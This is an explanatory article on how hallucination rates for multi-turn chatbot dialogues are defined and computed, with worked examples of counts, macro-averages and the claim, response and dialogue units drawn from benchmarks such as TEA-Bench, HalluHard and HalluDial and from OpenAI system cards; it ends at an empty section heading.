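# Measuring hallucination rates across multi-turn dialogues: counts, averages and empty denominators

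## What is a hallucination rate for dialogues, and what has to be labelled?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not they have anything to base it on. A hallucination is a statement by the model that is untrue or that its evidence does not support, and a hallucination rate measures how often this happens. When each question gets a single answer, the rate is the number of answers with hallucinations divided by the number of questions. Dialogues are harder to measure because the model replies several times, some replies contain nothing that can be checked, and conversations vary in length. Anyone computing the rate for dialogues first has to decide what to count and what to divide by.

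### Unsupported or untrue

Researchers use "hallucination" in two senses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", so statements are judged against the facts. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking conversations claim by claim, applies the word to statements that the available evidence or the conversation contradicts or fails to support. Under this second definition, a true statement can still be a hallucination if the material available to the model doesn't support it.

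*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factuality, a term it reserves for agreement with the world. In one example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, then asks where the games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In another, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. By late 2024 this answer is false, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned.

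*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion over the word "hallucination" back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the original article did not support, even a correct one. As models became more capable and began answering questions without a source text, the meaning widened to factual error in general. In the paper's example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. The paper proposes that every evaluation should specify its "reference world", the body of facts against which it checks claims, and a rule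 for what happens when two sources conflict.

Some statements are neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence. For dialogue, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the conversation or the external knowledge, and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from them. Under Liu and colleagues' proposed definition, a claim makes an output a hallucination only if it is false in the reference world, not if its status is unknown. When three annotators working with Lewis and colleagues labelled 888 claims from dialogues, they found 213 that lacked evidence and only 8 that the evidence contradicted, even though the sample deliberately included extra conversations with suspected contradictions. A rate that counted only contradictions would have missed nearly all of the unsupported claims.

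The dialogue scores examined from here on therefore depend on whether statements are supported. A statement is *grounded* if it can be traced to an accepted source, and the evaluator has to specify which sources are accepted. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots that comfort people in distress, accepts what the user has said and what the model has looked up with tools such as a map or a weather service. Lewis and colleagues accept a reference text plus claims that passed the check in earlier turns. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to cite its sources, which an automated judge then fetches and reads. In one of its examples, a model cites the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but describes the questions as time-sensitive. The SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim fails although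 the citation is correct.

### Why a conversation is harder to score than an answer

Replies in a conversation depend on one another. Fan and colleagues ran three-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, and in the tasks that required citations the hallucination rate rose in later turns. This seems to be partly because models repeat their errors, as between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the requests, which tend to start broad ("build this") and narrow to a single function or bug, leaving less room for hallucination.

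An evaluator therefore needs a rule for errors that persist. Sui and colleagues label each reply on its own text. A café invented in the second reply does not count against the third unless the third mentions it again, in which case both replies are hallucinated. The model's earlier inventions never count as support for later ones. No labelling rule can stop replies in their set-up from depending on earlier ones, however. The user is a second language model playing a part, and it voices doubt after a hallucinated reply. The model under test then has to deal with that doubt, so an early hallucination can change the rest of the conversation.

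Conversations also differ systematically in length. In 365 dialogues that Sui and colleagues selected for quality, those with users who wanted something practical to do averaged 8.73 messages, counting both sides, while those with users who wanted to feel heard first averaged 13.47. Fan and colleagues avoid this variation by stopping every conversation after three replies, which makes comparisons cleaner but doesn't reflect how people usually talk.

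Some replies state no facts. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, used a scheme from linguistics to sort conversational turns into six kinds of speech act: giving objective information, disclosing feelings or opinions, advising, agreeing or disagreeing, asking, and acknowledging. Fact-checking applies most obviously to the first kind. A question usually asserts nothing, and an acknowledgement tells the other speaker only that the message arrived. Such replies make up a good part of emotional support. Across the nine models that Sui and colleagues tested, each with and without tools, the average share of replies containing factual content ranged from about 52 to 83 per cent.

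The treatment of opinions and feelings can determine the reported hallucination rate. Dziri, Milton and colleagues reported that more than 60 per cent of the responses in three widely used collections of human conversations were hallucinated. They counted a personal opinion or feeling as a hallucination if the background document did not contain it, and such statements made up over half of the hallucinations in all three collections. This is a fair criticism of data meant to train a model to stick to its sources, but the figure is not comparable with a rate that leaves opinions out.

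Lewis and colleagues object that later automatic checkers also score opinions and admissions of ignorance as false claims. Their annotators put 227 of the 888 claims outside the scope of checking, mainly because they were subjective, and marked another 22 as abstentions, where the speaker declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* (2024) proposes identifying and removing the sentences that need no factual judgement, then checking the rest.

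An older approach gave such replies their own class. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of about 5,600 conversations in which a bot answers from Wikipedia, classed replies like "That's nice" as "generic". Annotators first asked whether a reply contained any information that the source did not support. If not, they asked whether it contained supported opinions or feelings, and whether it contained supported facts. A reply with none of these was generic. Under this scheme, generic replies made up 5.3, 13.2 and 12.7 per cent of the three older collections of human conversations.

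The "generic" class came from BEGIN, a benchmark that Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* to test automatic checkers. They included it because a metric should not treat an acknowledgement, or an honest "I don't know about that", as being as bad as a misleading statement, and that reason still holds. But "generic" is narrower than "without factual content". Under the FaithDial rules, a bot that says it loves surfing has hallucinated, since no source supports the feeling, whereas Sui and colleagues exclude personal reflections from the check. The two projects also wanted different conversations. The FaithDial annotators had to rewrite generic replies to include information from the source, which makes sense for a bot meant to inform, but somebody who has just lost a job may be better served by sympathy alone.

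### Two labels, three counts

The scores need only two yes/no labels for each response. A *response* is one reply by the model within a dialogue, meaning everything the user sees between two of their own messages. The first label records whether the response contains at least one checkable factual statement. If it does, it is a *factual response*. The second label applies only to factual responses and records whether any of the factual content is unsupported. If so, the response is a *hallucinated response*.

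Which content counts as checkable is a matter of convention. Sui and colleagues look for content that relies on a concrete situation: places, events, times, weather and named things. They exclude sympathy and advice that would suit anyone, such as keeping a journal or listening to music.

In an invented example, a woman writes that she has failed her driving test and is sitting in a café because she does not want to go home. The model replies that this sounds like a rotten afternoon and asks what happened. She explains that she stalled at a junction and that her next test is on 14 March. The model replies that she can practise junctions until 14 March. She says she still feels awful. The model suggests some air and adds that Rowan Park is two streets away and stays open until nine. She says she might go. The model tells her to be kind to herself tonight and perhaps to write down how she feels.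 The model does not look anything up during the dialogue.

| Response | Content | Checkable fact? | Any of it unsupported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sympathy and a question | No | – |
| 2 | The date of the next test | Yes | No |
| 3 | A named park, its distance and its closing time | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Encouragement and general advice | No | – |

The date in the second response is grounded because the woman supplied it. Rowan Park may well exist and may even close at nine, but nothing in the conversation supports this, so the response is hallucinated. If the model had first found the park and its opening hours on a map service, the same sentence would have been grounded. If it had only suggested a walk, the response would have contained no factual content.

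Three counts summarise the dialogue: the number of responses (*T*), the number of factual responses (*F*) and the number of hallucinated responses (*H*). Here T = 4, F = 2 and H = 1. Every hallucinated response is also a factual one, so H ≤ F ≤ T.

Yes/no labels don't record how much of a response is hallucinated. A response with one invented detail among five sound ones gets the same label as a response that is invented throughout. Such mixtures are common. Two linguists examined 200 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, one of the three collections in the study by Dziri, Milton and colleagues, and found 42.3 per cent partly hallucinated and 19.7 per cent wholly so. Leaving aside the treatment of opinions, both groups would count as hallucinated under the yes/no scheme.

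### Three ratios

From T, F and H come three ratios, and they are easy to mix up.

The *factual share*, F/T, is the proportion of all responses that contain factual content. In the example, it is 2/4, or 50 per cent. It measures how often the model makes checkable claims, but not whether those claims are correct.

The *hallucinated share*, H/T, is the proportion of all responses that contain unsupported factual content, here 1/4, or 25 per cent. It is useful for someone who wants to know how often a user will encounter an unsupported statement in a whole conversation, including its sympathy and small talk.

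The *conditional rate*, H/F, is the proportion of factual responses that contain unsupported content. Here it is 1/2, or 50 per cent. It addresses a different concern, which is how likely a response is to be at least partly unsupported when it makes a factual claim.

People call both of the last two "the hallucination rate", although one is double the other for the same four replies. A single results table can mix the two kinds of rate. In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues divide hallucinated claims by verifiable claims, which is like H/F but counts claims. In coding, they divide hallucinated responses by all responses, which is H/T, because a function call is hard to check outside its program. Their summary column averages the four domains, so it combines three rates based on claims with one based on responses. That average is 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search,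 a model that Anthropic has since superseded.

To turn a set of labels into a published score, an evaluator must first choose the unit, which may be the single claim, the response or the whole dialogue. The evaluator must also decide whether to count all responses or only the factual ones. A dialogue made up entirely of sympathy and questions has F = 0, so H/F is undefined, and the evaluator must choose whether to drop that dialogue, score it as zero or report it separately. To average over a test set, the evaluator can either give each dialogue equal weight or pool all the responses first, which gives long dialogues more weight.

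## How do response labels become a score for a dialogue and for a test set?

Sui and colleagues define TEA-Bench's hallucination scores in six equations. They count responses, report separate scores for all responses and for factual ones, and average over dialogues. The scores also depend on the language models that generate both sides of every dialogue and on another prompted model that labels the responses.

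### The dialogues behind the scores

TEA-Bench (Sui et al., ACL, July 2026) contains 81 scenarios of people in distress. The descriptions come from ExTES, a dataset for emotional-support chatbots, and each is more than 30 words long. A language model added a plausible time, city and type of place to each description. The example in its instructions is somebody who has just been laid off, sitting in a New York café on a January afternoon. The researchers then used a map service to find real coordinates and place names, and discarded implausible combinations by hand.

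The model under test starts without these details but can look them up. It has 31 optional tools for maps, weather, news, Wikipedia, music, Reddit and basic utilities, including two that return the user's local time and location. Weather and news queries return results for the time of the scenario, so conditions are the same for every model no matter when the test runs. The simulated user never sees what the tools return.

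The simulated users are either action-oriented or emotion-oriented. Action-oriented users feel better by doing something and respond well to a concrete suggestion, while emotion-oriented users want understanding before they will accept advice. Both start with a message that only hints at the problem, and both can end the conversation when they have had enough. Otherwise it stops after 15 turns. Sui and colleagues count every message from either side as a turn when they describe their dataset. If the limit counts turns the same way, a dialogue that opens with the user has at most seven responses from the model. Ratios from such small counts are coarse. With one factual response, the conditional rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

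The nine models, each with and without tools, make 18 configurations. A separate judge model rated the quality of the emotional support from 0 to 4 on five scales. The published averages match values possible with 81 dialogues per user type, so each configuration seems to have had 162 dialogues, one for every pairing of scenario and user type.

### What the labeller checks and what it lets through

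The labeller, a prompted language model, runs after each response. If it finds content that depends on a concrete situation, it splits that content into the smallest pieces of information it can and looks for each piece in the user's messages or the tool results. If it cannot trace or justify even one piece, it labels the whole response hallucinated. It also writes a short description of the most prominent invention, which is passed to the simulated user as something to doubt.

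A response that offers only sympathy or general advice adds one to T and leaves F and H alone.

The labeller also accepts common-sense elaboration, which affects a different count. Once a park is grounded, the model can call it quiet or mention its trees without further evidence. The response still counts as factual because of the park, and the embellishment cannot make it hallucinated. If the park is next to a noisy building site, calling it quiet is an error that the score doesn't count. The labeller also accepts vague references to something grounded, such as "a nearby park" or "a short walk away". Only named or uniquely identifiable things need strict grounding, so a vague suggestion has an advantage over a precise one.

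Sui and colleagues checked a sample of 150 responses against human judgement. The arithmetic below takes the labels as correct.

### Six equations

Let Tᵢ, Fᵢ and Hᵢ be the numbers of responses, factual responses and hallucinated responses in dialogue *i*. Let N be the number of dialogues in the test set and N′ the number of those with at least one factual response. In this notation, the equations are:

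| Score | Name in TEA-Bench | For one dialogue | For the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual share | Fact. | Fᵢ/Tᵢ | (1/N) × sum of Fᵢ/Tᵢ over all dialogues |
| Hallucinated share | Halluc. | Hᵢ/Tᵢ | (1/N) × sum of Hᵢ/Tᵢ over all dialogues |
| Conditional rate | Halluc. Rate | Hᵢ/Fᵢ, if Fᵢ > 0 | (1/N′) × sum of Hᵢ/Fᵢ over dialogues with Fᵢ > 0 |

The conditional rate runs over a smaller set of dialogues, those for which H/F is defined.

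All three of TEA-Bench's test-set scores are *macro-averages*, meaning that the evaluator scores each dialogue and then takes the plain mean of those scores. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* gives an example that groups by topic instead of dialogue, with two programs that each pick out documents on one topic. One picks 20 documents and is right about 10 of them, a precision of 0.5. The other picks 100 and is right about 90, a precision of 0.9. The macro-average is 0.7, whereas pooling all 120 picks gives 0.83.

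Sui and colleagues average this way so that every interaction contributes equally and neither long dialogues nor dialogues packed with facts dominate the result. This makes sense for emotional support, where each dialogue represents one person's troubles and a talkative person's should not count for more. But all dialogues contribute equally only to the factual share and the hallucinated share, because a dialogue without factual responses contributes nothing to the conditional rate. Weighting dialogues equally also gives individual responses different weights, since a single factual response in one dialogue counts as much as eight in another.

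A benchmark can avoid part of this choice by giving every conversation the same number of responses, T. For the 200 coding conversations in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues divided the number of hallucinated responses by the total of 600. Because T is the same for every conversation, averaging the 200 per-conversation shares would have given the same figure.

TEA-Bench is somewhat unclear about the unit. The main text describes the conditional rate as the ratio of hallucinated content to all factual content, while the formula in the appendix divides one number of responses by another. The two rates can differ a good deal. In the conversation about the failed driving test, one factual response gave a grounded date, and the other gave a park, its distance and its closing time, none of them grounded. The conditional rate is therefore 75 per cent if each detail is counted separately (three of four)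 and 50 per cent if responses are counted (one of two).

The formula is the better guide to what the published numbers mean, because nobody could compute a ratio of content from the labeller's output. The labeller splits each response into pieces, but it returns only whether the response has factual or advisory content, whether it contains a hallucination and, if so, the most prominent one. It does not return the number of grounded and ungrounded pieces.

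### Four dialogues, worked through

Suppose a test set consists of the driving-test conversation (dialogue A) and three others. In the long dialogue B, the model mostly gives factual responses and invents something in two of them. In dialogue C, it only offers sympathy and asks questions. In dialogue D, it mostly offers sympathy but gives one factual response, which is fully grounded. Dialogue B has more responses than TEA-Bench seems to allow, but the numbers are easy to follow.

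| Dialogue | T | F | H | F/T | H/T | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Macro-average** | | | | **37.5%** | **11.25%** | **25%** |

The mean factual share across the four dialogues is (50 + 80 + 0 + 20) / 4 = 37.5 per cent. The mean hallucinated share is (25 + 20 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 11.25 per cent. The mean conditional rate excludes dialogue C, so it is (50 + 25 + 0) / 3 = 25 per cent.

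C contains no factual statements, and D contains one, which is correct. Both therefore have a hallucinated share of zero, but only D has a conditional rate. That rate is also zero, so it lowers the average rate, while C does not affect the average.

### Why the averages do not multiply

Within any dialogue that has at least one factual response, the three ratios fit together:

H/T = F/T × H/F

The F on top of one fraction cancels the F at the bottom of the other. In dialogue A, 50 per cent of 50 per cent is 25 per cent. In B, 80 per cent of 25 per cent is 20 per cent, and in D, 20 per cent of zero is zero. The hallucinated share is therefore how often the model gives factual responses multiplied by how often those responses contain hallucinations.

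The average hallucinated share is 11.25 per cent, but the product of the two averages, 37.5 per cent and 25 per cent, is 9.375 per cent. Both figures are correct, because the average of a set of products usually differs from the product of the averages.

Dialogues A, B and D, without C, show where the difference comes from. Their factual share averages 50 per cent and their conditional rate 25 per cent, so the product of the averages is 12.5 per cent. Their hallucinated share averages 15 per cent, which is 2.5 points more. This gap is the *covariance* of the factual share and the conditional rate, a measure of whether the two tend to rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each dialogue's differences from the two averages, then averaging the products. A's factual share and B's conditional rate each equal the average, so the products for A and B are zero. D is 30 points below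 average on the factual share and 25 points below on the conditional rate. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.25 gives 0.075, and dividing by three dialogues gives 0.025, or 2.5 points.

Putting C back adds nothing to the sums of F/T and H/T but raises the number of dialogues from three to four. Both averages shrink to three quarters of their size, to 37.5 and 11.25 per cent, while the conditional rate stays at 25. The gap shrinks in the same proportion, from 2.5 to 1.875 points. In general:

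average H/T = (average F/T × average H/F) + (N′/N) × covariance

Here the average of H/F and the covariance are both computed over the N′ dialogues with factual content. For the four dialogues, 9.375 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 11.25.

Multiplying the average conditional rate by the factual share can also overestimate the average hallucinated share. If the only factual response in D were hallucinated, D would combine a low factual share with a conditional rate of 100 per cent. The average hallucinated share would rise to 16.25 per cent and the average conditional rate to 58.3 per cent. The multiplication would then give 21.9 per cent, which is higher than the actual 16.25 per cent.

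A reader with only two of the three published scores therefore can't calculate the third. Dividing the original 11.25 by 37.5 gives 30 per cent, which is a valid ratio but not the conditional rate that the formula defines.

### The published scores

The table below gives results for four of the nine models that Sui and colleagues tested. All are older than today's leading models. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "8B" means the model has about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The last column is the factual share multiplied by the conditional rate, a figure that is not in the paper.

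| Model | Tools | Factual share (%) | Hallucinated share (%) | Conditional rate (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 82.38 | 21.60 | 24.95 | 20.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 77.61 | 14.72 | 18.44 | 14.31 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | No | 75.71 | 54.59 | 64.92 | 49.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Yes | 65.74 | 17.25 | 21.01 | 13.81 |
| Qwen-plus | No | 75.98 | 57.26 | 68.81 | 52.28 |
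| Qwen-plus | Yes | 83.24 | 30.05 | 34.89 | 29.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 52.28 | 8.78 | 11.41 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 51.95 | 5.41 | 7.16 | 3.72 |

The product is lower than the hallucinated share in every row and for the five models not shown. Across all 18 configurations, the gap ranges from about 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points, far too much to come from rounding. If the published rates leave out dialogues with no factual responses, as the formula requires, the covariance must be positive in every configuration. This would mean that in dialogues where a model stated facts more often, a larger proportion of its factual responses tended to be hallucinated. However, scoring dialogues with no factual responses as zero would also lower the product, so the table alone does not establish that the covariance is positive.

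Both hallucination measures were lower with tools for all nine models. The improvement was large for Gemini-2.5-flash and slight for Qwen3-next-80B, whose conditional rate fell from 62.49 to 57.57 per cent. The factual share fell for seven models and rose for two, so tools did not simply lead models to state more facts.

Part of the improvement comes from what counts as evidence. Without tools, only the user's own words count, so a café the user has not mentioned is scored as hallucinated even if it exists. The instructions may also matter, because Sui and colleagues report using the same ones in all experiments, and they tell the model to find nearby parks or quiet places for a stressed user. Without a map, a model may well make up a park. The scores without tools are probably a poor guide to how often the same models would invent places under instructions written for a chatbot that cannot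 look anything up.

The hallucinated share and the conditional rate can also rank models differently. With tools, Qwen3-32B has a lower hallucinated share than the much larger Qwen3-235B (24.13 against 25.50 per cent) but a higher conditional rate (34.03 against 31.44 per cent). The larger model states facts in more of its responses (about 78 per cent against 68), so its hallucinated share is higher even though a smaller proportion of its responses that state facts contain hallucinations.

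The type of user also changes how often a model states facts. In all 18 configurations, the factual share was higher with action-oriented users than with emotion-oriented ones. For Qwen3-8B with tools, it was 73.72 per cent with action-oriented users and 30.19 per cent with emotion-oriented users. The overall figure of 51.95 per cent is halfway between them because the benchmark gives both types equal weight. The same model would have a lower factual share in a service whose users mostly want to be listened to.

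## Does it matter whether claims, responses or dialogues are counted?

TEA-Bench counts responses. Other evaluators count single claims or whole dialogues, and the choice can change the rate severalfold for the same text. In the four dialogues worked through above, the average hallucinated share was 11.25 per cent, yet two of the four, or 50 per cent, contained a hallucination.

### The same errors in different places

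Suppose a model holds ten dialogues and gives five responses in each, with four factual claims per response. Ten of the 200 claims are unsupported. A response or dialogue counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one unsupported claim.

| Where the ten unsupported claims fall | Claims | Responses | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each dialogue | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| All in one dialogue, within three responses | 5% | 6% | 10% |

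The claim rate is the same wherever the errors fall, but the response and dialogue rates depend on how clustered the errors are. When every response has four claims, the response rate is between one and four times the claim rate, and it reaches the upper limit in the first row.

When responses differ in length, the share of responses containing an error can be lower than the share of claims that are wrong. If one response contains sixteen claims, all wrong, and nine others contain one correct claim each, 64 per cent of the claims are wrong but only 10 per cent of the responses contain an error.

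Someone about to act on a single statement will care most about the claim rate. The dialogue rate suits an operator who wants whole sessions to be free of hallucinations, though a session with one hallucination counts the same as a session with many.

### The chance of at least one error

A simple formula links a small unit to a larger one. Let p be the probability that a small unit contains an error, so that the probability of no error is 1 − p. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one unit makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that n units are all free of errors is then 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one error is:

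1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, a response with four claims has an 18.5 per cent chance of containing an error, and a dialogue with twenty claims has a 64.2 per cent chance.

The result approaches 100 per cent as n grows, so dialogue rates are comparable only between conversations of similar length. If half of the messages are the model's, TEA-Bench's selected dialogues average roughly 4.4 responses with action-oriented users and 6.7 with emotion-oriented ones. If every response had a 10 per cent chance of containing a hallucination, the formula would give dialogue rates of 37 per cent for the first group and 51 per cent for the second, even though the model was equally reliable with both. A model could also lower its dialogue rate just by ending conversations early.

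Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that knows little about a topic will probably get several things about it wrong. Suppose half the dialogues concern familiar topics, on which the model never hallucinates, and half concern unfamiliar ones, on which it hallucinates in 20 per cent of its responses. The overall response rate is 10 per cent, and for dialogues of five responses the formula gives a dialogue rate of 41 per cent. The true rate is 33.6 per cent, because 67.2 per cent of the unfamiliar dialogues contain a hallucination and none of the familiar ones do.

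Repetition, which Fan and colleagues found among incorrect references, has a similar effect. When errors cluster like this, the formula's answer is too high. If a user challenges an invented claim and the model then becomes more careful, errors spread out more evenly and the answer is too low.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) published both turn and dialogue rates in *HalluDial*, so we can see how far off the formula is in practice. They took conversations from FaithDial, gave each model the relevant background knowledge at every turn and had it write the next reply. They trained a judge model to label each reply, and counted a dialogue as hallucinated if any of its turns was. The dialogues average 4.48 turns, each with one reply from the model. The last column below applies the formula to that average and is not in the paper. All the models are long out of date.

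| Model | Turns (%) | Dialogues (%) | Dialogues by the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.87 | 36.96 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 5.52 | 22.72 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.79 | 13.43 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.77 | 11.70 | 11.8 |

The formula predicts the rate well for both GPT-4 models but overestimates it for the other two, by 3.3 points for Llama-2-7B-chat. Part of that gap comes from using an average length when real lengths vary, because each extra turn raises the prediction by less than the one before. This effect is probably small, since an equal mix of three-turn and six-turn dialogues would lower the prediction by only about a point. The rest of the gap suggests mild clustering.

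The clustering in these figures cannot come from the model repeating its earlier hallucinations, because Luo and colleagues filled the earlier turns with correct reference replies. When they used the model's own replies instead, Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinated in 10.62 per cent of turns and 36.68 per cent of dialogues. The formula gives 39.5 per cent of dialogues, so the gap between the formula and the observed rate is no wider than it was with reference replies. There is no sign that early hallucinations led to later ones, perhaps because the model received new knowledge at every turn.

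Counting responses and counting dialogues rank all eleven models in Luo and colleagues' main table in the same order. Every model faced the same dialogues with the same number of turns, so none could gain or lose from having longer dialogues. But models can differ in how many claims they make per response, so counting claims can change the order.

### Claims and responses in OpenAI's system cards

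The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's document about the model's safety testing, gives error rates for both claims and responses. OpenAI measured both on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. In the table, gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, gpt-5-main is the faster version, and o3 and GPT-4o are their predecessors. OpenAI has since replaced all four.

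| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The first two columns differ in severity as well as in unit. The claim rate includes minor errors, while the response rate counts only responses with at least one major error. This helps explain why the two rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal.

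If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5 per cent error rate imply about 7.5 claims per response, of which about 0.34 are incorrect. If errors were independent, about 29 per cent of responses would contain at least one. Many of the errors must be minor, because clustering alone is unlikely to explain why only 4.8 per cent of responses contain a major error. If every error were major, those responses would have to contain about seven each, which is nearly every claim in a response of typical length.

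The choice of measure also reverses one comparison. o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o on claims (12.7 against 12.9 per cent) but worse on responses (22.0 against 20.6). By the same arithmetic, o3 makes about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8, so o3 has more chances to make a major error. More of its errors may also be major. The differences are small, and both rankings may be unreliable.

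gpt-5-thinking does better than o3 whether claims or responses are counted, but the size of the improvement differs. OpenAI reports a 65 per cent lower hallucination rate for claims and 78 per cent fewer responses with a major error.

The third column shows whether a model reduced its errors by making fewer claims, a problem that some combined scores address by rewarding correct claims. GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response and gpt-5-main made 5.9, so a little of gpt-5-main's advantage when responses are counted probably comes from saying less.

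In December 2025, the two units produced very different figures for GPT-5.2 on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that 93.9 per cent of ChatGPT answers with search were free of errors, so 6.1 per cent had at least one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a hallucination rate below 1 per cent in each of five fields, including law and finance, with browsing enabled.

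The prompts differed, and the system card doesn't restate the unit for the five fields. But the figures are compatible if the second figure is a claim rate. With eight independent claims per response, a claim rate of about 0.8 per cent would put an error in 6.1 per cent of responses. OpenAI noted in the announcement that claim rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims.

The measure changed again in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, both use conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports how often the new model makes any error in its response and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. Neither card's section on hallucinations describes a claim rate.

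These results are not directly comparable with the series that began with GPT-5, because the conversations are now deliberately difficult and any error counts, whereas previously only a major one did. A higher share of responses with errors than gpt-5-thinking's 4.8 per cent would therefore not show that the newer models are worse. On the new measure, OpenAI found substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship it replaced.

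Counting responses that contain any error penalizes long answers, because each additional claim could be wrong. In HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, longer answers instead have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI describes no such length correction for hallucinations. Length has less effect on how often a model repeats a flagged error, because each conversation contains one specified error to repeat. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

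### How HalluHard chooses its claims

A claim rate depends on the rules used to list the claims. HalluHard has 950 seed questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Each one opens a conversation, and a second language model writes the two follow-up questions.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three domains and sampled five claims at random from each response. That gives at most 1,500 claims per domain.

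Citations determine which claims can enter the denominator, the number of verifiable claims. In law, the prompt limits the extractor, another language model, to statements that the response ties to a cited authority. The extractor skips statements without a source, expressions of uncertainty, and references listed at the end that it cannot match to a particular statement. The prompts for research and medicine are similar.

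Requiring a citation gives the judge something definite to check, but it also leaves uncited claims out of the score. A response with nine uncited fabrications and one correctly cited case would have a hallucination rate of zero. The benchmark instructs models to cite a source for every sentence that relies on one, but the score doesn't penalize responses that break this instruction.

A single claim can also contain several statements. In law, a claim is a cited authority together with everything the response says about it, and the grader rejects the claim if any part of that description lacks support. The rule of at least one error therefore applies within each claim. A model that describes a judgment in one cautious sentence has fewer chances to make an error than a model that adds the facts of the case and the court's reasoning. This strictness probably contributes to the rates in research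 and medicine, which exceed 70 per cent for every model without web search.

The judge is instructed to record no hallucination when it can't open a source. The formula counts only verifiable claims, so these cases should be left out of the denominator. Including them would lower the rate.

Sampling a fixed number of claims from each response keeps long responses from dominating. Suppose one response makes 5 claims, of which 1 is hallucinated (20 per cent), and another makes 45, of which 18 are (40 per cent). Counting every claim gives 19 out of 50, or 38 per cent, because most of the claims come from the long response. Sampling five claims from each would give three hallucinations out of ten on average, or 30 per cent, which is the mean of the two responses' rates. The sampled rate describes a typical response better, but it doesn't reflect that someone who reads both responses will meet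 19 hallucinations.

Responses with fewer than five claims still carry less weight, and a response with no extractable claim carries none. GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced 1,267 legal claims for scoring out of a possible 1,500, an average of 4.2 per response, so some of its responses had fewer than five.

Fan and colleagues also present sampling as a partial remedy for models that raise their accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims. Sampling keeps the number of claims similar across models, but a model that makes five safe claims per response will still get a better rate than one that makes five difficult claims.

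### Whole responses in coding

For coding tasks, Fan and colleagues' HalluHard scores whole responses. The judge checks each response for invented packages, faulty installation commands and misused functions, and a single such error makes the whole response count as hallucinated. The judge stops checking a category once it finds an error there, so its output can't later be turned into a rate per function call.

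Similar hallucination rates are little evidence that a model is equally reliable in two fields if one rate is a share of claims and the other a share of responses. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search has a rate of 29.2 per cent of claims in medicine and 29.0 per cent of responses in coding. If every medical response had five claims and errors were independent, 82 per cent of medical responses would contain a hallucination. If the errors were instead concentrated in as few responses as possible, the figure would be 29.2 per cent.

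The overall average gives all four domains equal weight, so the coding rate can decide which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5-mini has a slightly better overall average than DeepSeek-Reasoner, at 75.9 against 76.8 per cent. It does worse across the three domains scored by claims, averaging 82.9 against 77.5 per cent, but its lower coding rate, 54.7 against 74.6 per cent, puts it ahead overall.

Someone choosing a model for programming may well want that result to count. But the coding gap depends partly on how much code each model writes per response, and a point in coding represents a different amount of error from a point in law.

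### Rates by position in the conversation

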